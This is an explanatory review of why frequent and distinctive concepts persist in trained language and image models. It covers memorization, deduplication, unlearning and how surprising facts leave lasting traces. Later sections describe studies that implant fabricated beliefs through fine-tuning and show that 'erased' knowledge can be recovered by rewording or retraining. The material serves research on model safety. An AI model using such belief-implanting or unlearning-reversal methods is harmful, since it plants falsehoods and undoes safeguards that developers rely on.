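# Why distinctive and overrepresented concepts are hard to suppress in trained models

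## What it means for a model to hold on to a concept

Most image generators draw Nintendo's Mario when a user asks for a "video game plumber", although the request never names him. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) documented this effect in a study of 50 well-known characters.

Generative models, the programs that produce text or images after training on very large collections of both, often return to a few concepts like Mario. Some of these concepts are overrepresented, meaning they appear in the training data far more often than comparable ones. Others are distinctive, meaning their features or wording set them apart, so that a few cues point to them and little else. Mario is both. Developers sometimes want to remove a concept for reasons of copyright, privacy or safety, but strong concepts often come back after training meant to remove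 them. It is unclear why this happens, whether overrepresented and distinctive concepts persist in the same way, and how far the answer for facts and pictures also applies to unwanted behaviours.

### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the model is trained to make these predictions on trillions of tokens of existing text. The text doesn't need to be labeled, because the right answer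 is whatever token comes next in it.

The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Barolo describes the loss as how surprised the model is by the actual next token.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. For each batch of text, the training program works out the gradient, that is, how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

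new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

One such update changes very little, and a model retains the sum of an enormous number of them. The same weights serve many purposes, with none reserved for Mario or for plumbing, so an update on one example also shifts the model's answers to others. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) centres on this interaction. Suppose one training step makes output *u* more likely. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another output *o* then changes by the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. Learning *u* therefore strengthens *o* if the gradients point the same way and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles. This is why differently worded passages about one character can reinforce each other, and why an attempt to weaken one passage can weaken related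 ones too.

The size of each update also matters. At the output layer, the push on the correct token's score equals one minus the probability the model already gave that token, so a token at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 0.9 gets only 0.1. How far the weights move also depends on the rest of the network. Still, frequency and surprise need separate treatment because repetition adds updates, while surprise makes a single update larger.

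Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning then makes answers that raters ranked higher more probable relative to those they ranked lower. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the updates make the rewarded ones more probable. All of these stages use gradient updates to adjust the weights learned in pretraining.

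The stages of training differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models, also called Olmo 3, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material and trained on 50 or 100 billion more from long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, which makes pretraining roughly 130 times as large. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, since post-training comes last and directly targets the behaviour users see, but they give some idea of how much earlier learning a late correction has to overcome.

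### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the research on images concerns diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes them as combining a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise with a learned one that reverses this. In training, the program adds random noise of some strength to a picture, and the network predicts the clean picture from the noisy one. Gradient updates then reduce the squared error of the prediction. When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average, which is blurry.

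To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, gets the network's prediction and moves part of the way towards it. It repeats this at successively lower noise levels, often for several dozen steps. In a common version, a step that reduces the noise level from 10 to 8 keeps 80% of the current image and takes 20% from the prediction. The blurry prediction sharpens as the noise falls and fewer pictures remain compatible with the current image.

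The network also receives the caption, which tilts its predictions towards matching pictures. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates that tilt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it with a network that received a class label, such as a breed of dog, instead of a caption. They withheld the label at random during training, so that a single network learned to predict both with and without it. Image generators that take captions use the same method. At each step the network makes a conditional prediction, with the caption, and an unconditional one, without it, and the program combines the two:

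guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

At w = 0 the caption has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the caption. Above 1 the program goes past that prediction, further in the direction in which the caption pointed. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely studied open model, is 7.5. If the brightness of some pixel is 0.40 without the caption and 0.44 with it, the guided value is 0.40 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.70. (Ho and Salimans define w so that it is lower by one; their 6.5 is the 7.5 used here.)

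Guidance can therefore turn a caption's slight tilt towards a red cap and a moustache into a picture where both are prominent. It also makes the pictures for a given caption less varied. Researchers still disagree about why it improves them. The usual explanation is that guidance strengthens the caption's signal, but Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, argue that it mainly restores variation that averaged predictions lack. A rule they derived from this idea gives a guidance scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any tuning. They also studied a small model that used class labels instead of captions. At high noise levels, where guidance made the images worse, the difference between the predictions with and without the label was almost all label information. At the lower levels where guidance helped, it was mostly the model's own errors. In that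 model, at least, the usual explanation fits the early steps of generation better than the later ones.

### Frequency, distinctiveness and salience

Captions complicate counting a concept in image data because they mention things the picture does not show and leave out things it does. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) searches captions and images separately for a concept and counts the pairs in which both match. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that the people and art styles they studied appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned them. Dividing a concept's count by the size of the data set gives its relative frequency, which can be compared across data sets.

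Dogs are common in any large collection of web photographs, but the concept is not distinctive. Fur, four legs and a tail also fit a fox or a cat, and the word "dog" doesn't specify the breed, colour or pose. Luffy, the pirate hero of the manga series *One Piece*, is distinctive but rare. A straw hat, a red vest and a scar under one eye identify him and hardly anyone else. The word "luffy" occurs 152 times in *Conceptual 12M* (2021), a collection of 12.4 million captioned images, while "hound", a much less common word than "dog", occurs 3,392 times.

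Models can learn concepts that are rare in their training data. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion models begin to produce a recognizable face or art style once the training data contain somewhere between 200 and 600 images of it. In the smaller of the two training sets, which has 2.3 billion images, 600 images is one in almost four million. They compared hundreds of concepts of different frequency within finished models, because training a new model for every count would cost far too much. This method assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally and that one face is as easy to learn as another, so the estimate cannot show whether a distinctive face needs fewer images than an ordinary one.

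A model can also hold a concept firmly without having memorized any single picture of it. Memorization means storing training content in a form that the model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly. A character, as He and colleagues point out, can appear in many poses and sizes, so a recognizable Mario is not necessarily a copy.

Frequency and distinctiveness are properties of the training data, while salience is how readily the trained model produces a concept when the prompt does not require it. The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for one, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), had described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues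 found weavers in only 13.6% of responses, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. The responses are better described as one dominant answer with a long tail of others.

The evidence so far suggests that models don't favour the river simply because writers have used it so often. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) report a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining corpus does not, on its own, predict which metaphor a model will favour. Their experiments also suggest that the preference predates post-training. They gave three base models the opening of a metaphor about time, preceded by a helpful assistant's greeting. Llama 3.1 completed it with a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly used a thief. Without the greeting, the completions were more varied. So a base model can already have a preference that hardly shows until a prompt or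 later training brings it out.

### Suppression and removal

Because a model's weights can hold information that doesn't appear in its output, it is hard to tell whether an attempt to get rid of a concept has worked. Suppression makes the model less likely to output the information, which may still remain in the weights. Removal changes the model so that the information can no longer be recovered from them. Techniques for either are called unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image models, and some aim only at suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey, treats suppression as the more practical goal because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters and may damage its other abilities. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adds an intermediate category, in which the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery may still be possible.

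*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging full removal of a concept by comparison with a model that never trained on any example of it. If the forget set, the examples that a method tries to remove, were ten photographs of dogs, a model trained from scratch without those ten would still draw dogs well, because thousands of others remain. A method could match that model by doing nothing. Removing the concept therefore means matching a model trained on no dogs at all. This standard is clear but seldom usable, since nobody can list every dog in a web-scale data set or afford to train the comparison model. Even a model that never trained on images of Mario might draw a moustached man in a red cap and overalls if the prompt spelled out each detail, so a reappearance is evidence of retention only to the extent that it exceeds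 what such a model could produce.

A toy network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how suppression can work. The network compresses a list of features into a smaller space and then reconstructs it. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis, so deleting the axis would destroy both. If training instead suppresses B by adjusting only the output side, the internal code for B survives, and restoring only the saved output bias makes the network detect B again. The paper counts B as recovered only if the detector responds to inputs that contain B and not to those that don't.

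Since the ideal comparison model is rarely available, researchers test a model by asking about the concept in another way, looking inside the model, and training it further.

Asking a model directly for an erased concept reveals little about whether the concept is gone. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note that an image model with "dog" erased responds to a request for a dog with a coherent picture of something else, just as a model does when given a meaningless string of letters. The picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or is avoiding it. They searched for unusual inputs that would bring the concept out, and also gave the models partly finished images to complete. Some concepts that had seemed erased under one of these probes reappeared under another. With language models, a very simple rewording can recover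 a fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that when the prompt included the stock phrasing of an answer and left only the "forgotten" name to fill in, the model supplied the name about 90% of the time, because the unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence around it.

Examining a model's internals avoids relying on the choice of prompt. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measures how much individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, promote or suppress a piece of knowledge in a language model. After unlearning, the neurons that carried the knowledge tended to remain, while others had begun to suppress it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a more direct intervention on image classifiers, which copies the original model's internal features for the "forgotten" class into the unlearned model and checks whether recognition returns. If it does, the later layers can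 still use those features. It is less certain that the earlier layers can still produce them, because the copied features came from the original model.

Further training tests how easily an unlearned model can recover the knowledge. The experimenter trains the model a little more and counts how often the lost answers return. If the training material contains the answers, any model would learn them, so the fair comparison is with how quickly a model that never had them does. If the answers return without being in the material, they must have been in the weights all along.

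## How repetition in training data creates strong memories

Each time a passage is repeated in training data, it produces another update that strengthens the model's memory of it. Web data contain many more repeated passages than the people who compile them intend. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four widely used text collections, including C4, which holds about 360 million web pages. A garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

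### Early measurements

Lee and colleagues removed repeated text (deduplication) in two ways. Their exact method deletes the extra copies of any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It finds these runs by alphabetically sorting the text that begins at every position in the collection, which puts identical passages next to each other. The approximate method compares whole pages. It cuts each page into overlapping five-token pieces, estimates what share of the pieces two pages have in common, and drops one page if the two are nearly the same. The exact method removed 7% of C4's tokens, and the approximate method removed 3% of its pages.

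"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained on the original C4 dataset and on two versions with repeated text removed. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model wrote were in runs of 50 or more copied exactly from C4. The figures for the two cleaned versions were 0.19% and 0.14%, and those models predicted ordinary text no worse. The models differed only in their training data, so this is good evidence that removing repeats reduces copying, but it doesn't show how much each additional copy contributes.

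Two studies from February 2022 measured that. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) called a passage extractable with *k* tokens of context if a model that always chooses its most probable next token completes the passage exactly when given the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights on roughly 500,000 sequences from their training data, the Pile. The models had to supply the last 50 tokens of each sequence.

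The extractable share grew with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so multiplying any of these factors by a fixed amount added a similar number of percentage points each time. A model ten times larger could complete 19 percentage points more of the sample. For the largest model, the share rose from 33% with 50 tokens of prompt to 65% with 450. A small share of passages with only a few copies were extractable, and that share rose steadily up to about 900 copies. The sample deliberately contained far more repeated text than the Pile does, so these percentages are useful for seeing trends but not for estimating how much of an ordinary page a model can recite.

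A good model might also complete a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models generate text without a prompt and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in the output. On average, a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once.

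That ratio implies an exponent. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the rate of generation rose roughly in a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

rate of generation = c × (number of copies)^α

Dividing the rate for ten copies by the rate for one copy cancels the constant c and leaves 10^α. Setting this equal to 1,000 gives α = log 1,000 / log 10 = 3, so doubling the number of copies multiplies appearances by 2³ = 8. If models reproduced the frequencies in their data, α would be 1 and ten copies would mean ten times as many appearances. The value of 3 is approximate because 1,000 is a rounded average and the real curves are not perfectly straight. The steep growth starts from a very low level, and even heavily repeated sequences appeared less often in the output than in the same amount of training data.

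The log-linear and power-law results describe different quantities. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages a model can finish after a long cue, which cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model produces a passage without any cue, which is closer to salience. A few extra copies of a passage can therefore make it far more common in uncued output while having much less effect on a test with long cues.

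The reason for such steep growth remains unclear. Part of it may be that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If more copies raised the probability of each of 20 tokens from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of the whole passage would rise more than 800-fold. By this reasoning, longer passages should have steeper curves, but Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same slope at every length they tried. Perhaps most of the gain comes in the first few tokens, and once the model has produced those, it is very likely to produce the rest of a familiar passage.

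Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original data and one on deduplicated data. The model trained on deduplicated data emitted about one-twentieth as much training text, measured by the number of distinct 400-character sequences.

Repetition is also linked to memorization in fine-tuning and in newer models, with exceptions. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), duplication accounts for most of what models memorized from two repetitive datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of Enron emails. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines passages that Comma, an open model, copied from its training data when it wrote without a prompt. The first 50 tokens of these passages appeared a median of 25 times in that data. For 40% of the passages, they appeared at least 100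 times. But for 18% they appeared only once, so a model can sometimes copy text that occurs once in its training data, at least in that exact form.

### An experiment with random repetition

Apart from the comparisons of deduplicated models, most of this evidence is observational. Researchers measured what the model had memorized from repeats that were already in the data. Repeated text tends to have more formulaic wording than other text, since much of it consists of licences, adverts and page templates. If a model recites a licence that occurs 500 times, the cause might be the 500 copies, the predictable wording or both. The comparison with GPT-2 identifies passages that any model could complete, but not those that are only easier than others to learn. An exponent of 3 therefore describes how memorization correlates with repetition in web text, and the effect of adding copies of a given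 passage could be larger or smaller.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions into a large set of web pages, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They used only some of these counts for the smaller collections. Because the counts were random, items with 64 copies were on average as simple, long and well written as items with none. If the model remembers the items with 64 copies better, by more than luck would explain, the copies must be the cause.

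Random assignment would not help if the web pages already contained the text to be inserted, so the researchers first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with it. Short test questions would have matched too many pages, so the researchers dropped those questions instead. They then inserted each item between two ordinary documents, as if it were another web page. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set.

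In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained eight models, one with the insertions and one without for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights) and training set size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). They also trained three small models that each received only one type of inserted material, for copyright, privacy or test questions. These matched the model that had received all three types, so the different insertions hardly affected each other.

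Comparing losses is a sensitive way to detect memory. The table gives the chance that the larger model, after 500 billion tokens, had a lower loss on a randomly chosen inserted item than on a randomly chosen left-out item of the same kind. A value of 0.5 means the loss contains no information about which item was in the training data, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

| Inserted material | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
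|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy was barely detectable by this measure. Most of the increase came between 4 and 64 copies, by which point the score had reached its maximum. The type of text also mattered, as 16 copies of a biography were easier to detect than 16 copies of a book passage.

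The number of copies a model seems to need before it remembers a text depends on the test. In the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller training set, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss measurably, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more. With the same training set, accuracy on three of the sets of test questions rose after just one copy. After 16 copies of a biography, that model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' finding about long prompts, and it means that a memory that is strong with one prompt can be almost undetectable with another.

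The larger models also memorized more at every number of copies, and needed fewer copies before any memory was detectable.

### Dilution and timing

Both training sets contained the same insertions, with the same number of copies of each. Yet on nearly every test, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from a given number of copies than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the corpus.

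A passage with 64 copies occurs 0.64 times per billion tokens in the smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens, and 0.128 times per billion in the larger corpus of 500 billion. If only relative frequency mattered, the model would remember this passage in the larger corpus slightly less well than one with 16 copies in the smaller corpus, which occurs 0.16 times per billion tokens. The larger corpus would need 320 copies to match the effect of 64 in the smaller one.

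The experiment is only a rough test of that prediction because it uses just two corpus sizes, and a larger corpus also changes the model in other ways, such as by making it better at predicting text in general. An older result suggests that the absolute number of exposures also matters. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the training data made a model about three times as likely to generate a sequence, regardless of how many copies of it the data contained. Additional passes don't change relative frequency, so if dilution were the whole explanation, they should have had no effect.

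A likely reason for dilution is the longer gap between copies. Training on the smaller corpus took 48,000 updates, so 64 copies were about 750 updates apart on average. Training on the larger corpus took 238,500 updates, so the average gap was about 3,700. More updates between two copies can undo more of what the model learned from the first.

Wei and colleagues tested this more directly with six more models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. They confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training but kept the number of copies the same. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them. Snapshots saved during training showed the memories fading once the copies stopped. When the insertions came only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when they were spread over the whole run. Closer packing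 alone can't explain this increase, because the copies were packed just as closely when they came only in the first quarter.

"No memory" here means the tests found none. Wei and colleagues point out that their tests set a lower limit on what a model has memorized, and they did not check whether the model would relearn the early passages unusually fast with further training. The result also comes from the smaller model size, which memorizes less to begin with.

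Dilution and early placement work well for something like a leaked password, which has a fixed number of copies in a known place. They are less useful against a concept like Mario. A web collection five times as large will probably contain about five times as many pages about him, so his relative frequency stays the same. Developers also usually shuffle their data, so these pages appear until the end of pretraining. The passages that faded in the experiment were followed by 75 billion tokens of other text, three times as much as the model had been trained on up to that point. Post-training is much shorter relative to the training before it, so there is little reason to expect a frequent concept to fade just because the post-training data doesn't mention it.

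### Popular and unpopular books

An item can also be overrepresented because many other texts discuss it. Wei and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Half of the passages came from books with more than 5,000 downloads, and half from books with fewer than 100. The researchers expected models to memorize the popular books better, since web pages are more likely to discuss them.

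The difference was small. The models with 1 billion weights memorized passages from popular and less popular books about equally well. Those with 8 billion gave slightly higher probabilities to passages from popular books and reproduced them slightly more often. The number of copies affected memorization of exact wording much more than the book's popularity did.

This comparison measured only how well the model recited passages, and it left out one of the main ways in which fame leads to repetition. A popular novel has more copies and quotations on the open web, but Wei and colleagues had removed pages that shared long stretches of text with the inserted passages. The passages were also random excerpts, and most discussions of a novel would not repeat the wording of an average page. A model might learn a great deal about Sherlock Holmes from such discussions without getting better at reciting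 a particular paragraph about him.

### Near-duplicates

Counting exact copies misses passages that differ by a few words. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested whether these near-duplicates also strengthen a model's memory of a passage. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, hid ten versions of each in public-domain books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. They then measured how well the model's loss separated these passages from similar ones it had not seen, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten versions each had four tokens replaced at random, the score was 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the score for a single copy.

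The three researchers extended this work to four other small models in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026). They measured the value of a near-duplicate as a fraction of an exact copy by training models with different numbers of exact copies and finding which number produced the same strength of memory as a set of near-duplicates. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, each near-duplicate was worth between 0.60 and 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, so ten of them produced about as strong a memory as six exact copies. With half of the tokens replaced, each was still worth between 0.13 and 0.19. A near-duplicate with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens of the original was worth 0.83 of an exact copy.

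The exact deduplication that many developers use misses near-duplicates because it removes only shared runs of at least 50 tokens. If two versions of a 100-token passage differ at the 34th and 67th tokens, the longest run they share is 33 tokens, so the program keeps both. Approximate deduplication doesn't reliably catch them either, because it compares whole documents, and two long pages can share a paragraph but differ everywhere else.

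Real data contain many near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose makers had already removed similar documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and searched a twentieth of the data for variants. From this they estimated that the whole collection held around 4,000 near-duplicates of each sequence within 14 edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of one token). Each of these adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so together they would add at least as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 or so actual exact copies add. Some variants come from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts. The researchers also estimated that removing exactly repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 variants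 per sequence within 20 edits. These figures apply to heavily repeated text, and a randomly chosen sentence would have far fewer variants.

Early studies that counted only exact copies, including those by Carlini and Kandpal and their colleagues, may have attributed some of the effect of near-duplicates to exact repetition. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues sampled had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had more near-duplicates than exact copies. Near-duplicates may also help explain why models memorize some passages that seem to occur only once.

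Paraphrases strengthen a model's memory of a particular wording less than near-duplicates do. When Shilov and colleagues had other language models reword 100-token passages, each paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, contributed 0.43 times as much. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original also contributed more, so most of their effect probably came from shared words rather than shared meaning. The researchers caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

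Varied wording can help models learn facts. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the paraphrase model with 8 billion weights was better than the exact-copy model at supplying details when prompted with only the person's name. It had apparently learned the facts in a form that depended less on a particular sentence. However, models trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original versions.

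Repetition can make a model memorize a specific text or what many texts have in common. Deduplication mainly reduces the first kind of memorization. It can remove duplicate copies of a page about Mario, but it leaves the thousands of differently worded pages about him.

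## How surprising content leaves a lasting trace

A model can also form a strong memory from a few exposures if the content was surprising, meaning that the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. Surprise is related to distinctiveness, but it depends on what the model has already learned. Mario's red cap, moustache and plumbing set him apart from other characters however often a model trains on text about him, but after a few thousand pages they are no longer surprising because the model has learned to predict them.

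### False, mundane and scrambled facts

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted made-up facts into a model during fine-tuning and measured how long they lasted. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-weight version of PaLM, Google's main language model of 2022. The researchers tested only five false facts, each two sentences long. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. Each fact had four or five keywords that made no sense in context, which for the Uranus fact were "Uranus", "79", "toilet", "epistemic" and "colonists". The researchers used another model to write 200 phrasings of each fact, so that any lasting memory would not depend on exact repetition.

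They also wrote two other versions of each fact with the same keywords. The mundane version used them sensibly, as in a statement that a spaceship has a single toilet. The scrambled version kept the opening words of the false fact and shuffled the rest. They called the collection Outlandish.

The model was being trained to follow instructions, with two examples per step. Before the insertions, its top prediction was never correct at any keyword's position. At some steps, the researchers replaced one of the two examples with an inserted text. They later stopped the insertions, continued the ordinary training, and checked whether the model's top predictions at those positions were still correct.

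After 200 presentations, the model still retained the false facts 10,000 steps later. After only ten, its recall fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and it could still predict some of the keywords after 10,000 steps. When the presentations were spread out, one every 1,200 steps (one in 2,400 training examples) was enough for the model to predict all the keywords.

The mundane and scrambled versions faded much sooner. The researchers plotted each type's decline without estimating its lifetime, but the order was clear. The most durable text fell somewhere between text that fits what the model knows and nonsense.

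This was an early result from a small set of facts, and the three types were compared only in the PaLM model with 8 billion weights. There is broader evidence that the false facts last, since they also did so in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion weights, in Google's Gemma 2B, and with two other fine-tuning datasets. According to the paper's abstract, they last for tens of thousands of steps, but the experiments ran for only 10,000 to 15,000. With two examples per step, 10,000 steps is 20,000 examples, which is little compared with the post-training of current models.

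### Later tests of durability

Later studies have tested parts of this result without repeating the three-way comparison. In the closest, *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts one after another. Most of the facts conflicted with what it had learned before, and one concerned a metal that melts when cooled. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement in two formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

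A surprising fact can therefore still be forgotten. Retention depended more on what the model learned afterwards than on how it had learned the fact. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact made no clear difference. Varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less than training on one repeated sentence does.

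The false facts may have lasted longer in PaLM than in Qwen3 because the later training was different. PaLM's later examples were ordinary instructions, and the weight changes they caused were almost at right angles to those from the false facts, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). Qwen3's later examples taught more invented facts in a similar format, and many of its wrong answers about an earlier fact contained material from a later one.

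Even when the model failed every question about a fact, the log-probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of its increase from training. This is evidence that a trace of the fact remained, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the model could still recover the answers.

A surprising fact can also persist without the model treating it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that supported a false claim. The model's belief in subtle falsehoods, such as a wrong account of how Roman concrete repairs itself, usually withstood challenges. Its belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that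 stated it. PaLM only had to predict keywords, so its lasting memories may have been just as fragile under questioning.

Pretraining can also leave traces, but measuring them only at the end can hide how much they faded. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked documents inserted during the training of OLMo 2, an open model. Those inserted before update 4,000 kept only 21% of their peak signal, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. Both groups were still about equally detectable in the finished model because the early documents had started with a stronger signal, which offset the extra forgetting. The stronger signal was probably due to the higher learning rate early in training.

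### Priming

The false facts also affected answers to unrelated questions. After learning that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, PaLM began to use "79" for their running speed. This effect is called priming, a psychology term for how one experience influences a person's response to the next.

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied priming with a much larger version of Outlandish, which has 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements through stories and falsehoods to shuffled words. In one, the feeling of joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. The researchers tested PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. They ran a separate experiment for each text, using it to replace one of the eight examples in each of 20 or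 40 consecutive batches.

They then gave the model the openings of other sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". The priming score compares the probability of the keyword before and after training, averaged over these openings:

priming score = average of (probability after ÷ probability before)

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 for sand and from 0.0002 to 0.01 for polluted water. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the priming score, which is their average, is 125. A score of 1 would mean no average change. Since the score measures relative change, a high value doesn't mean the model usually gives the new answer. "Vermilion" is still only 1% or 2% likely here. But models did produce primed words when they wrote freely. In one model's continuation of a sentence about polluted water, the water was often a muddy brown but could also be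 vermilion.

The memorization score is the same ratio for the original text. It measures how much more likely the keyword has become in the context where the model learned it.

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts that they could measure before training, including length, readability and the model's overall loss. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its context. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 10⁻³ and very little when it was above. The pattern held for all three model families. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them.

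Priming was much weaker when the openings had a different theme, so "vermilion" spread mainly to other questions about colour. The link between surprise and priming was also much weaker when the text was only in the prompt and the model did not train on it.

### Why an improbable word has a large effect

The push on a correct token's score equals one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for a keyword with probability 0.01 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001. These pushes are nearly equal, but the first keyword is above the priming threshold and the second is far below it, so the size of the initial push cannot explain the threshold.

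The total change that learning requires differs much more. To become almost certain, a keyword with probability 0.01 has to gain 4.6 in log-probability, while one with probability 0.00001 has to gain 11.5. The rarer keyword gets nearly full-sized updates over more presentations, and each update can affect other predictions. Surprise therefore matters most early in learning, and another page about Mario's cap adds little once the model reliably predicts it.

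Sun and colleagues found that bigger gains in memorization brought more priming over the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They said they did not know the mechanism.

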